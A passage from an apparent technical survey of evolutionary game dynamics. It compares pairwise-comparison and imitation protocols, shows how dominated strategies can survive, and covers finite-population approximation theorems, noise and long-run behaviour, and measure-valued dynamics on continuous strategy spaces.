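with equality only when nobody switches. This property is known as positive correlation. It does not imply that average payoffs rise over time, because the payoffs themselves change as players move. In Hawk–Dove, a population that starts with only Doves moves from an average payoff of 1 to an average of 1/2.

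### Hawk–Dove without imitation

When Hawks make up less than half of the population, they earn 1 − 2x more than Doves. Under Smith's rule, each Dove switches at that rate and no Hawk switches, so

ẋ = (1 − x)(1 − 2x) for x ≤ 1/2.

Above 1/2 only Hawks switch, and ẋ = −x(2x − 1). The only rest point is the Nash equilibrium x = 1/2.

When x is below 1/2, the replicator equation has an extra factor of x, because a Dove must meet a Hawk before copying one. The table compares the speeds.

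| Share of Hawks | Smith's rule | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.0097 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.072 |
| 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.0248 |

The ratio between the two speeds is 1/x, so it falls from 100 when 1 per cent of the population are Hawks to about 2 near equilibrium. Because the ratio varies with the state, changing the unit of time cannot make the two speeds equal at every state.

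The equation for Smith's rule also has an exact solution. Since

1/((1 − x)(1 − 2x)) = 2/(1 − 2x) − 1/(1 − x),

the time needed to go from 0 to x is ln((1 − x)/(1 − 2x)). For x = 0.45 this is ln 5.5, or about 1.7 time units, compared with 7.8 for the replicator equation from a start of 1 per cent. If Doves drew their candidate from the two strategies with equal probability, Smith's rule would take 3.4 units.

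The population can move away from x = 0 because every Dove's list of strategies includes Hawk, even when there are no Hawks. A lone Hawk would earn 2 and a Dove earns 1, so Doves begin to switch at rate 1. This assumes that a Dove can work out what a Hawk would earn without having seen one. A driver can often estimate the travel time on an empty road from its length and speed limit, but an animal or a firm may have no comparable information.

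### How a dominated strategy can survive

Pairwise comparison also has a cost. Strictly dominated strategies, which die out under the replicator equation, may survive indefinitely under Smith's rule.

Consider three strategies with current payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 and population shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The average payoff is 0.65, so under the replicator equation the middle strategy shrinks at rate 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Under Smith's rule, it gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from the worst strategy and loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the best, so it grows at rate 0.10. It grows despite its below-average payoff because players on the worst strategy compare that payoff with their own, which is lower.

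If payoffs stayed fixed, players would abandon the worst strategy, and the middle one would then decline. A dominated strategy can survive only in a game where payoffs keep changing, so that some players are always doing even worse and may switch to it. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, build such a game in three steps, extending an earlier analysis by Berger and Hofbauer.

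The analysis starts with a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it, for example −2 for a loss and 1 for a win. The only Nash equilibrium has equal shares of the three strategies. Under Smith's rule this equilibrium is unstable, and the population settles into a cycle around it.

Next they add an exact copy of Scissors, called Twin. Scissors and Twin always earn the same, so they attract players from other strategies at equal rates, and each loses players in proportion to its own share. With Scissors as strategy 3 and Twin as strategy 4, subtracting one equation from the other gives

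ẋ_3 − ẋ_4 = −(x_3 − x_4) Σ_j φ_3j.

The difference between the shares of Scissors and Twin can only shrink, and Hofbauer and Sandholm show that, unless the population starts at an equilibrium, it tends to zero. The population then cycles around a state where each strategy has a share of 1/6, so Twin's share repeatedly rises above 1/6.

Finally they lower Twin's payoff by a small amount d at every state, so that Scissors strictly dominates Twin. But the differential equation changes only slightly, so by a theorem on attractors it still has an attracting set close to the old one. From most starting points, Twin's share stays above some positive level and exceeds 1/6 infinitely often.

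For example, when d = 0.3 and the population is 80 per cent Paper, 10 per cent Rock and 5 per cent each of Scissors and Twin, Scissors earns 0.6, Twin 0.3, Paper −0.1 and Rock −1.5. Paper players switch to Twin at rate 0.4 and Rock players at rate 1.8, so the total inflow is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.50. Twin players leave for Scissors at rate 0.3, but there are so few of them that the outflow is only 0.015. Twin's share therefore rises steeply, although Scissors grows even faster. Later Rock becomes common, Scissors and Twin both lose players, and the cycle begins again.

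The proof does not establish how large d can be, so Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles numerically for the game with payoffs of 1 and −2. Under Smith's rule, Twin's share repeatedly reaches at least 10 per cent for d up to 0.31, 5 per cent for d up to 0.47 and 1 per cent for d up to 0.66. These are large handicaps in a game where a win is worth 1. If players instead compare each candidate with the population's average payoff, the 10 per cent threshold falls to d = 0.14, because Twin must then beat the average rather than just a player's own poor payoff.

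Their main theorem extends the result from Smith's formula to every dynamic with four properties: Lipschitz continuity, positive correlation, Nash stationarity and innovation, which means that an unused best response starts to grow if the population is not at equilibrium. The proof replaces Rock–Paper–Scissors with a game whose payoffs push the population away from the centre of the triangle of states and inwards from its edges. In the ring between, the direction of the payoffs turns gradually through 180 degrees. The ring contains no equilibrium, so the population enters it and circles forever. Adding a slightly inferior twin then gives the result, but without the bound of 1/6, because a dynamic in this larger class may be biased against the twin.

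Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace the survival of dominated strategies to an advantage for rare strategies. In the equation for Scissors and Twin, the rarer strategy catches up because players consider both equally often. It has no such advantage under the replicator equation.

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that sensible people would never play a strategy they know to be dominated, but doubt that players in a large, complicated game would recognise one. Recognising one requires comparing two strategies at every population state, whereas Smith's rule requires comparing only their current payoffs. Dominated strategies can also survive only if play fails to settle down, because any solution that converges has a Nash equilibrium as its limit, where nobody uses a dominated strategy.

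### Choosing between the two families

The choice of rule should depend first on what players can observe. Imitation suits farmers who see which crops their neighbours grow and how well those crops do, while pairwise comparison suits commuters who can look up travel times for every route. Neither rule requires players to know the average payoff.

Pairwise comparison requires more accurate payoff information than proportional imitation does. Suppose that strategy A always yields 1, while B yields 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.6. If players apply Smith's rule to single results, an A-player sees a gain of 2 in a fifth of comparisons and switches at an average rate of 0.4. A B-player sees a gain of 1 in four-fifths of comparisons and switches at an average rate of 0.8. The flows balance when a third of the population uses B, although B is strictly dominated. Under proportional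 imitation, both flows are multiplied by x_A x_B, so the flow towards A is always twice the flow towards B, and B dies out. Results that depend on sign preservation therefore need players who compare expected payoffs, or at least averages over many trials.

Smith's rule also depends on how the modeller counts strategies. If Hawk is listed under two names, a Dove has two chances to find it, and the growth rate of the Hawk share at 10 per cent Hawks doubles from 0.72 to 1.44. The replicator equation gives the same total share of Hawks however many names they have. This makes imitation the safer assumption when there is no natural list of options.

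If new strategies can enter, on the other hand, pure imitation is a poor model. A small amount of experimentation is enough to remove its extra rest points. Suppose that players mostly imitate but give direct comparison a weight ε:

φ_ij = ((1 − ε)x_j + ε)[F_j − F_i]_+.

For any ε > 0 this protocol preserves signs, so the proof above applies and every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, a Hawk–Dove population that starts with no Hawks reaches 45 per cent Hawks in about 7.7 time units, roughly as long as pure imitators take when starting from 1 per cent.

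The same small weight can also let dominated strategies survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the replicator equation a weight of 0.9 and Smith's dynamic a weight of 0.1 in a Rock–Paper–Scissors game where a win yields 1 and a loss yields −1.1. The population again approaches a cycle, and a copy of Scissors with slightly lower payoffs survives. A modeller who allows for even occasional experimentation can treat every rest point as a Nash equilibrium, but has to show that play converges before ruling out dominated strategies.

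## From N players to a differential equation

How far a finite population deviates from the solution of the mean dynamic depends on the number of players, the length of time and the revision protocol. The strategy set is finite throughout.

### The finite-population process

Let X^N(t) be the population state of N players at time t. Each player's clock rings at rate R, so the N clocks together ring at rate NR. At state x, players switch from strategy i to strategy j at total rate N x_i φ_ij(x), and each switch moves a share 1/N of the population from i to j. Doubling N makes switches twice as frequent but halves the effect of each, so for every N the expected change in the state per unit of time is V(x), the right-hand side of the mean dynamic.

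Other constructions lead to the same equation. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, let one player revise at each of the times 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. Kolokoltsov (2014), in *The evolutionary game of pressure (or interference), resistance and collaboration*, gives each pair of players a clock that rings at a rate proportional to the difference between their payoffs, divided by N. When it rings, the player who earns less copies the other. This is proportional imitation without a separate decision about whether to switch.

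Chance matters a great deal over short periods but much less over longer ones. In the Hawk–Dove population with 200 Hawks among 1,000 players, the expected number of new Hawks in 0.01 time units under Smith's rule is 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, almost half the expected change. Over a whole time unit, the mean dynamic predicts 220 new Hawks. If switches were independent, the standard deviation would be about 15, less than a tenth of the predicted change. It is smaller still because Doves switch more slowly once Hawks are more common.

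### Drift, noise and Grönwall's inequality

The proof that large populations follow the mean dynamic starts by splitting the random path into two parts:

X^N(t) = X^N(0) + ∫₀ᵗ V(X^N(s)) ds + M^N(t).

The integral is the drift, which adds up the expected movement at the states the population visits. The remainder M^N(t) adds up the differences between actual and expected movement. It is a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is zero whatever has happened so far.

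The next step is to measure M^N. Its changes in separate periods are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. One switch moves the state by 1/N in two coordinates, a distance of √2/N, and contributes 2/N² to the variance. The expected number of switches up to time T is at most NRT. Multiplying the two gives

E|M^N(T)|² ≤ 2RT/N,

so the noise is typically of order 1/√N. With R = T = 1 and 10,000 players, the square root of the bound is 0.014.

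Even a small push away from the solution x(t) can have lasting effects, because the population then moves according to the drift at a slightly different state. Let D(t) be the distance between X^N(t) and x(t), and let L be the Lipschitz constant of V. The two drifts differ by at most L·D(t), so

D(t) ≤ D(0) + max|M^N| + L ∫₀ᵗ D(s) ds,

where the maximum is over all times up to T. Grönwall's inequality turns this statement, which has D on both sides, into a bound on D. If a function u satisfies u(t) ≤ a + L∫₀ᵗ u(s) ds for all t up to T, then u(t) ≤ a·e^(Lt).

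We can show this by repeatedly inserting bounds on u into the integral. Any constant bound u ≤ B gives u(t) ≤ a + BLt, and inserting this new bound gives u(t) ≤ a + aLt + B(Lt)²/2. With each repetition, the term containing B gains a power of Lt and a larger factorial in its denominator, so it tends to zero. The other terms sum to a(1 + Lt + (Lt)²/2 + …) = a·e^(Lt).

Applied to D, the inequality gives

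max D ≤ (D(0) + max|M^N|) e^(LT).

It remains to bound the largest value of the noise over the whole period. By Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that |M^N| reaches a level a at any time up to T is at most E|M^N(T)|²/a². If the population and the solution start at the same state, choosing a = εe^(−LT) yields

P(max D ≥ ε) ≤ 2RT e^(2LT)/(Nε²).

For fixed T and ε, the right-hand side tends to zero as N grows.

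### The theorems and their conditions

Kurtz proved a much more general result in 1970, for random processes that move by jumps. Grassi sets out a version for population games. V must be Lipschitz, and the initial states must converge to some x_0. There are three further conditions:

1. The expected movement per unit of time converges to V, uniformly over all states.
2. The expected total distance covered by jumps per unit of time stays bounded as N grows.
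3. The contribution of jumps longer than some length δ_N tends to zero, where δ_N itself tends to zero.

Then for every T and every ε > 0, the probability that the population stays within ε of the solution throughout [0, T] tends to one. The last two conditions hold when players switch one at a time, because each jump has length √2/N and jumps occur at a rate of at most NR.

Sandholm (1999; journal version 2003) applied Kurtz's theorem to games in *Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information*. He requires the switching probabilities to be Lipschitz in the population state, and interprets this as a lack of exact information, since players who know the state only roughly will not react sharply to a tiny change in it. The probabilities may also depend on N if this dependence disappears in the limit, which covers populations in which players do not meet themselves. The theorem does not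 cover players who always switch to an exact best response.

Kurtz's theorem has no error bound for a given N. Benaïm and Weibull supply one that falls exponentially. For N large enough and any initial state, the probability that some share deviates by ε or more during [0, T] is at most

2m·e^(−cε²N),

where m is the number of shares that can vary freely. With two strategies m = 1, and the bound is 2e^(−cε²N). The constant c depends on the game and the protocol, and it must also depend on T. The wording of their lemma suggests that one c works for every T, but this fails near an unstable equilibrium, where small deviations grow exponentially over time.

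An exponential bound shrinks much faster as N grows than one proportional to 1/N. In a Hawk–Dove population that fluctuates around equilibrium under imitation of success, the probability that the share of Hawks differs from its equilibrium value by at least 0.1 at a given moment is a few in ten thousand with 1,000 players and less than one in 10²⁵ with 10,000.

### How many players are enough?

Benaïm and Weibull leave it to the reader to work out c and how large N must be. Kara and Martins prove a bound in which every constant is explicit, using only undergraduate probability. They say plainly that they do not aim to strengthen the earlier results. If v is the maximum speed of the mean dynamic, their bound holds for

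N > [ (2T e^(LT)/ε) · (L + (2vR/L)(e^(2LT) − 1)) ]³.

If ε = 0.1 and T, R, L and v all equal 1, the first factor is 54.4 and the second is 13.8. Their product is 749, and its cube is about 4.2 × 10⁸. The theorem therefore applies only to populations of more than 420 million, even though each player revises only once on average over this time span.

This number comes from the method of proof. Kara and Martins compare the random path with its average path, and then the average path with the equation's solution. The threshold concerns only the second comparison. The average path does not solve the equation exactly, because the average of V over random states differs from V at the average state. To bound the difference, they treat states within N^(−1/3) of the average separately from those further away. The error bound shrinks as N^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many players.

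Their own variance bound gives a better rate, because the average distance from the mean is at most the standard deviation, which is of order N^(−1/2). Using this bound directly reduces the threshold from 420 million to about 9,300. If V is smooth, the error in the average path is even smaller, of order 1/N, because deviations in opposite directions cancel to first order. Kolokoltsov likewise derives convergence rates for averages of smooth functions of the state rather than for whole paths.

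The first comparison is also loose. Kara and Martins check the random path at a list of times and add up the probabilities of failure. With the constants as printed, the failure probability at the threshold is about 0.0002. However, the last step of the proof replaces 3ε by ε/2, which should multiply 1/ε² by 36, not by 9/4 as in the theorem, and should also lengthen the list of times. With these corrections, the probability is about 0.018.

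Doob's inequality covers all times at once. With the same values, the bound from the previous subsection is about 1,480/N, so about 30,000 players are enough for a failure probability of 5 per cent. The bound is still a worst case, because the factor e^(LT) does not account for drift that pushes the population back towards the solution.

Simulations confirm that far fewer players can be enough. In *Mean Dynamics*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm simulate 1,000 players in a coordination game under twelve combinations of decision rule and payoff information. The mean dynamic is a very good approximation in all of them, even for exact best response, which is discontinuous. At this size, the choice of rule matters more than the noise. When 700 players start on one strategy and 300 on the other, some rules lead everyone to the first strategy and others lead everyone to the second.

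### Fluctuations around a rest point

Near a rest point the expected movement is close to zero, so most of the movement is random. Kurtz's theorem implies only that a population that starts there stays nearby for a fixed time. Sandholm therefore studies √N(X^N − x*), the deviation from the rest point x* magnified by √N. As N grows, this process approaches a diffusion, a continuous random motion, with a linear drift given by the derivative of V at x*.

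He works through two examples, each with two populations of N players who play against each other. In the first, the game is matching pennies, where one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A revising player looks at one opponent and plays the best response to that opponent's strategy. If both populations start with equal shares, the variance of each share after time T is approximately

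(1 − e^(−2T))/(4N).

It soon levels off at 1/(4N), which means a standard deviation of 0.005 with 10,000 players.

In the second example the players want to coordinate, and each reviser samples three opponents. At equal shares the noise has the same strength as before, but the equilibrium is unstable. The variance is now

[(e^T − 1)/4 + (1 − e^(−5T))/20]/N.

With 10,000 players, the standard deviation grows from 0.007 at T = 1 to 0.06 at T = 5, and the population soon moves to one of the two states where everybody coordinates. The mean dynamic would stay at equal shares forever. Kurtz's theorem still holds, because the variance at any fixed T tends to zero as N grows. But the time for which the approximation holds near an unstable equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of N.

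### Same equation, different noise

The mean dynamic depends on the difference between inflow and outflow, while the noise depends on their sum. Two protocols with the same mean dynamic can therefore produce very different fluctuations.

Under imitation of success in the Hawk–Dove game, players switch to strategy j at rate x_j(F_j + 1). At x = 1/2 both strategies earn 1/2, so each Dove turns Hawk at rate 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and each Hawk turns Dove at the same rate. Across both directions, this gives 0.75N switches per unit of time. Each switch changes x by 1/N, so together they add 0.75/N to the variance of x per unit of time.

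The drift works against this. Near x = 1/2, the replicator equation reduces a small deviation at rate 1/2 and its square at rate 1. The variance settles where the two effects balance:

variance = 0.75/N.

The standard deviation is √(0.75/N), or 0.087 with 100 players and 0.0087 with 10,000. Under proportional imitation, however, nobody switches when payoffs are equal, so the noise vanishes at x = 1/2. Only Doves switch below this point, and only Hawks switch above it. A population with an even number of players therefore moves to exactly one half and stops. Starting from 600 Hawks among 1,000 players, this takes about ten time units on average.

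The table compares four protocols whose mean dynamic is the replicator equation. The last column gives the probability that Hawks die out early when a single Hawk enters a large population of Doves.

| Protocol | Total flow at x = 1/2 | Standard deviation, N = 100 | Standard deviation, N = 10,000 | Lone Hawk dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of success, K = 1 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.0087 | 67% |
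| Imitation of success, K = 3 | 1.75 | 0.132 | 0.0132 | 80% |
| Proportional imitation, single results | 0.375 | 0.061 | 0.0061 | 0% |
| Proportional imitation, expected payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Under proportional imitation, noise returns when players compare single results instead of expected payoffs, because at x = 1/2 they still see others who happened to do better.

The figures in the last column come from the rates at which players adopt and abandon the Hawk strategy when Hawks are very rare. With K = 1, Doves copy each Hawk at rate 3, and each Hawk switches to Dove at rate 2. Starting from one Hawk, the number of Hawks grows on average, but the chance that it falls to zero before it becomes large is 2/3. Under proportional imitation, a lone Hawk earns more than any Dove and never switches. The mean dynamic predicts the same growth in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a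 new strategy with a single adopter becomes established.

A modeller who observes only average behaviour therefore cannot distinguish these protocols, however accurate the data. Fluctuations around equilibrium could help tell them apart.

### Why the guarantees stop at a fixed time

All the approximation theorems above fix T first and then let N grow. Over unlimited time, a finite population may do something the mean dynamic never does.

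Imitation is the clearest case. Benaïm and Weibull consider processes in which nobody switches to an unused strategy and, whenever some but not all players use a strategy, there is a positive probability that one of its users abandons it. With certainty, everyone in such a population eventually uses the same strategy and continues to do so forever. Imitation of success in Hawk–Dove has both properties, so one of the two strategies eventually disappears by chance, even though the mean dynamic converges to equal shares from any mixed starting point.

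With K = 1 and 100 players who start near equal shares, a direct calculation from the switch rates gives an average wait of roughly 200,000 time units, and the Hawks nearly always die out rather than the Doves. With 1,000 players, the average exceeds 10⁵⁰ time units. Under proportional imitation based on expected payoffs, neither strategy dies out in an even-numbered population, because all switching stops at x = 1/2 and the second property fails.

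Benaïm and Weibull prove that such waiting times are typical of attractors, sets of states that draw in all nearby solutions of the mean dynamic. A population that starts close enough to an attractor stays near it for a random time that grows at least exponentially with N. They also show that if time goes to infinity before N does, large populations spend almost all their time near a set that contains every rest point and cycle of the mean dynamic. This set includes unstable rest points, so the result is consistent with a Hawk–Dove population that ends up as all Doves.

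Noise can also prevent permanent absorption. Under the logit protocol, a revising player chooses strategy j with probability

e^(F_j/η) / Σ_k e^(F_k/η).

A small η makes the best strategy very likely, but every strategy keeps a positive probability. The same is true under imitation if players occasionally pick a strategy at random. In both cases, the population can reach any state from any other. In the long run, the fractions of time spent in each state approach the stationary distribution, which does not depend on the starting state.

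This distribution may be a poor guide to behaviour over shorter periods, as a coordination game shows. Suppose that two players who both choose A earn 1 each, two who both choose B earn 2 each, and a mismatch earns nothing. With logit choice and η = 0.25, the mean dynamic has two stable rest points, one with about 2 per cent of players on B and one with almost 100 per cent. In the stationary distribution for 100 players, states near the second are more than 10⁸⁰ times as likely as states near the first. Yet a population of 100 that starts near the first takes on the order of 100,000 time units to leave, and a population of 1,000 takes more than 10³⁷.

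Sandholm and Staudigl develop the tool for calculating such probabilities with any finite number of strategies, a sample-path large deviation principle. It assigns a cost to each path that the population might take over a fixed period. The probability that the population stays close to a given path is roughly

e^(−N × cost).

A path's action is zero if the path solves the mean dynamic and positive if it moves against the drift. To estimate how long the population takes to escape from a stable state, one finds the path out with the least action. Because the action is multiplied by N, even a small difference between two routes makes the one with less action overwhelmingly more likely in a large population.

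Their theorem requires that the probability of choosing each strategy stays above a positive minimum, so it covers logit choice and imitation with random experimentation but not pure imitation. They apply it to waiting times and stationary distributions when the mean dynamic has a single state that attracts all solutions. They also find the costs explicitly for logit choice in potential games, which include many models of traffic congestion. They leave games with several stable states to later work. With two strategies, as in the coordination game above, the stationary distribution follows directly from the switch rates.

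Much of the earlier work on long-run behaviour kept N fixed and let the probability of mistakes tend to zero, usually with all mistakes equally likely. Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, which Sandholm and Staudigl consider more realistic in some settings. The order of limits also matters, because letting N grow first leads to the mean dynamic and its stable states, while letting time grow first leads to the stationary distribution. For a thousand players who each revise once a day, the mean dynamic is the more useful guide in the coordination game, since the wait for an escape from a stable state is far longer than the age of the universe.

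### Players who carry an individual state

In the models so far, only a player's strategy can change. In many applications, each player also has a changing state, such as savings, health or battery charge, that affects what the player can do next. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) shows that stationary equilibria in a model of this kind correspond to Nash equilibria of a suitably constructed ordinary population game, and uses this correspondence to propose equations in which individual states and behaviour evolve together.

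In 2026, Grassi proved a finite-population approximation for a similar model. Each player has a state s from a finite set and a policy u, a rule that specifies an action for every state. There are two independent clocks. When the first rings, the player takes the action that the policy prescribes, and the state changes at random with probabilities that depend on the action. When the second rings, the player may switch to another policy under a revision protocol. The population state is the joint distribution μ, where μ[s, u] is the share of players who are in state s and use policy u. Its equation has two parts:

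rate of change of μ[s, u] = net flow from changes of state + net flow from revisions of policy.

In Grassi's example, the players are mobile devices that choose their transmission power. More power improves the signal but drains the battery faster and interferes with other devices. Empty batteries recharge at random times. Devices revise their policies by proportional imitation, using each policy's expected discounted reward in their current state.

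The proof treats each pair (s, u) as a strategy in an ordinary population game. Every change of state or policy moves one player from one pair to another, so a jump is again of order 1/N, and the three conditions of Kurtz's theorem hold. If the players' initial states and policies follow the distribution μ(0), the population converges in probability to the solution of the equation at every fixed time. Grassi assumes only that rewards are continuous in the distribution of players, which is too weak for his proof that the solution is unique. Lipschitz rewards are enough, and the rewards in the battery example are Lipschitz if the signal has some background noise.

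The extension makes the population state much larger. If a device has five charge levels, with no choice when the battery is empty and one, two, three and four power settings at the other levels, there are 24 policies and 120 pairs of state and policy. A hundred devices cannot fill all 120 pairs, so the equation approximates the share in any single pair poorly, even if it approximates totals such as the average charge well. The extension also adds noise that persists at equilibrium. Proportional imitation stops when no policy offers a gain, but batteries continue to drain and recharge, which causes fluctuations of order 1/√N.

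## Writing the dynamic for a continuum of strategies and choosing a distance

Prices, waiting times and locations vary continuously, so a finite list cannot contain every option. *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces* (Almi, Durastanti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar example from biology, birdsong, in which a strategy is an acoustic frequency. The strategy set S is now a compact metric space. "Metric" means that any two strategies s and s′ have a distance d(s, s′), and on the real line "compact" means closed and bounded. The standard example is the interval [0, 1].

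### From shares to measures

The population state is a probability measure μ on S, which assigns to each set B of strategies the share μ(B) of players who use a strategy in B. Strategy s earns F_μ(s), or F(s) for short. If players meet in random pairs and s earns f(s, s′) against s′, then

F_μ(s) = ∫ f(s, s′) dμ(s′).

At a Nash equilibrium, no strategy earns more than the population average ∫ F_μ dμ.

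The war of attrition shows why a list of shares or a density curve is not enough. Two players compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses how long to hold out, up to a limit M. The one who holds out longer wins the prize, and a tie splits it. Both players lose payoff in proportion to the time until the first gives up. Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces*, give the unique equilibrium, which Bishop and Cannings found in 1978. For V = 2 and M = 3, about 63 per cent of players choose times between 0 and 2, with density e^(−s/2)/2. Nobody chooses a time between 2 and 3, and the remaining 37 per cent hold out until exactly 3. A measure can describe this whole population, but a density cannot describe the players at exactly 3, and a list of shares cannot describe those spread between 0 and 2.

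Cleveland and Ackleh (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory on Measure Spaces*, point out that in many models a population that starts with a smooth density ends up concentrated on the single fittest strategy. The limit is a point mass, which has no density, so they work with measures rather than densities from the start.

### Inflow, outflow and the reference measure

In earlier sections, the switch rate included the frequency with which a candidate strategy comes up. For a continuum, Anderson's formulation separates the two. Players draw candidates from the reference measure λ, and φ(s, s′) says how readily a player with strategy s switches to s′ once s′ has come up. For every set B of strategies, the mean dynamic is

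dμ(B)/dt = ∫_S ∫_B φ(s, s′) dλ(s′) dμ(s) − ∫_S ∫_B φ(s′, s) dμ(s′) dλ(s).

The first term is the inflow to B, from players at any strategy s who draw a candidate s′ in B and switch to it. The second is the outflow, from players in B who switch to any candidate in S. Moves within B appear in both terms and cancel. If B is the whole of S, the two terms are equal, so the total share stays at one.

Now let players respond in proportion to the gain, φ(s, s′) = [F(s′) − F(s)]_+, and draw candidates from the population itself, so that λ = μ. Both terms are then integrals over the same pairs of players, and they combine:

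dμ(B)/dt = ∫_B ∫_S ([F(s′) − F(s)]_+ − [F(s) − F(s′)]_+) dμ(s) dμ(s′)
 = ∫_B ∫_S (F(s′) − F(s)) dμ(s) dμ(s′)
 = ∫_B (F(s′) − F̄) dμ(s′),

where F̄ = ∫ F dμ is the average payoff. The second line uses the identity [a]_+ − [−a]_+ = a, as in the finite case. This is the replicator dynamic on a continuum.

If λ is fixed instead, the same φ gives Smith's rule, and any other sign-preserving φ that depends on the state only through payoffs gives another pairwise-comparison dynamic. Modellers usually take λ to be uniform. This choice affects the dynamic, because players never consider strategies in regions where λ puts no weight, and they find strategies sooner in regions where it puts more.

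The continuous version of Hawk–Dove, in which strategy s earns 1 − m + s(1 − 2m) when the population average is m, shows the difference between the two. Suppose everybody starts at s = 0.2. Each strategy s then earns 0.8 + 0.6s, so a higher s would pay more. Under the replicator dynamic nothing happens, since players have nobody else to imitate. Under Smith's rule with uniform λ, a player leaves 0.2 at rate

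∫ 0.6(s − 0.2) ds = 0.192,

where the integral runs from 0.2 to 1. Those who leave spread out over all strategies above 0.2, with the highest density near 1. No strategy gains a positive share by itself, because a uniform λ gives each single strategy weight zero. A point mass can therefore only shrink or stay the same under this rule.

With n strategies, a uniform λ gives each of them weight 1/n instead of the usual weight of one. Anderson writes that this choice recovers the classical pairwise-comparison equation, but it also slows Smith's rule by a factor of n. On the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1, players at 0.2 leave at a total rate of 2.16 under the usual convention. With 101 grid points the rate is 19.44, and it has no finite limit as n grows. With weights of 1/n, the two rates are 0.196 and 0.192, both close to the continuum rate. The replicator dynamic needs no correction because its candidate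 weights are the population shares, which always add up to one.

### Two ways to measure distance

On a continuum of strategies, whether a sequence of population states converges can depend on the choice of distance. Ambrosio, Fornasier and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Inhomogeneous Evolutionary Games*, say that games with infinitely many strategies long lacked a general theory, partly because it was unclear which distance between probability measures was most suitable.

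The two main candidates compare the average of a test function g in one population with its average in the other, and take the largest difference over all permitted g. The total variation norm permits every measurable function with values between −1 and 1:

‖μ − ν‖_TV = sup { ∫ g dμ − ∫ g dν : |g| ≤ 1 }.

The total variation distance between two population states μ and ν is twice the largest difference between the shares μ(B) and ν(B) over all sets B of strategies. For a finite list of strategies, it equals Σ_i |x_i − y_i|, where x_i and y_i are the shares of the population using strategy i in the two states.

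The bounded-Lipschitz metric d_BL uses the same formula but allows only test functions g that also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′). Such a function cannot change much between nearby strategies.

Under these definitions, populations at 0.50 and 0.51 are 2 apart in total variation but only 0.01 apart in d_BL. Total variation allows g to be 1 at 0.50 and −1 at 0.51, while d_BL allows it to change by at most 0.01 between them.

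The difference is just as large for a grid. Divide [0, 1] into n cells of equal width and put a share 1/n of the players at each midpoint. To turn the uniform distribution into this one, move every player to the midpoint of their cell. The longest move is 1/(2n) and the average move is 1/(4n), so the average of a permitted g changes by at most 1/(4n). The function that gives the distance from s to the nearest midpoint attains this bound, because its average is 1/(4n) under the uniform distribution and zero on the grid. Hence

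d_BL = 1/(4n),

or 0.025 with ten cells and 0.0025 with a hundred. In total variation the distance stays at 2 for every n, because g can equal 1 at the midpoints and −1 everywhere else.

A sequence μ_n converges weakly to μ if ∫ g dμ_n tends to ∫ g dμ for every bounded continuous function g. On a compact S, this is equivalent to d_BL(μ_n, μ) tending to zero. Convergence in total variation implies weak convergence, but the grid example shows that the converse is false.

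Weak convergence does not guarantee that the share of players in a given set converges to the share in the limit population. If everybody plays 0.5 + 1/n, then as n grows the population converges weakly to one in which everybody plays 0.5. The share of players above 0.5 is one for every n but zero in the limit. A modeller who cares about such a share, for instance because a tax applies above some price, needs to show separately that few players end up near the threshold.

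### Two definitions and some related distances

The bounded-Lipschitz distance has two slightly different definitions. Anderson requires the size of g and its Lipschitz constant each to be at most 1, while Ambrosio and colleagues and Almi and colleagues require their sum to be at most 1. Throughout this report, d_BL follows Anderson's definition.

For two point masses a distance d apart, the second version works out as follows. Let M be the largest absolute value of g and L its Lipschitz constant. The values of g at the two points differ by at most 2M and by at most Ld. With M + L = 1, the smaller of these limits is largest when they are equal:

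2M = (1 − M)d, so M = d/(2 + d).

The distance is therefore 2d/(2 + d). At d = 0.01 it is 0.00995, close to the first version's value, but at d = 1 it is 2/3 instead of 1. Halving a function that satisfies the separate bounds makes it satisfy the combined one, so the two distances never differ by more than a factor of two. They agree on which sequences converge, but an error bound or Lipschitz constant from one paper may need adjusting before it can be used with a paper that chose the other version.

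The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that players would have to move to turn one population into the other. By Kantorovich duality, it is also the largest difference between the two populations' averages of g, over all g with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and without a limit on the size of g. Adding a constant to g does not change this difference. If no two strategies are more than 2 apart, as on [0, 1], a suitable constant brings g between −1 and 1, so W₁ and d_BL are equal. With prices from 0 to 100, however, a population all at 10 and one all at 60 are 50 apart in W₁ but only 2 apart in d_BL. The unit matters too, since a difference of one cent counts as 0.01 if prices are in euros and as 1 if they are in cents.

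For the version with the combined bound, Ambrosio and colleagues show that W₁ lies between the bounded-Lipschitz distance and 1 + D times that distance, where D is the radius of the smallest ball that is centred at a strategy and contains all the others. On [0, 1] this ball is centred at 0.5, so D = 0.5 and the factor is 1.5. Point masses at 0 and 1 attain this factor.

The Prokhorov distance between two population states μ and ν is the infimum of the ε > 0 for which every set B satisfies μ(B) ≤ ν(B^ε) + ε, and the same with μ and ν exchanged, where B^ε contains all strategies less than ε away from B. Roughly, two states are close if one can be turned into the other by small changes of strategy for most of the population and arbitrary changes for a few. Van Veelen and Spreij (2008), in *Evolution in games with a continuous action space*, note that this distance also metrizes weak convergence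 and is never more than half the total variation distance.

The next table shows how far a population in which everybody plays 0 moves under three changes.

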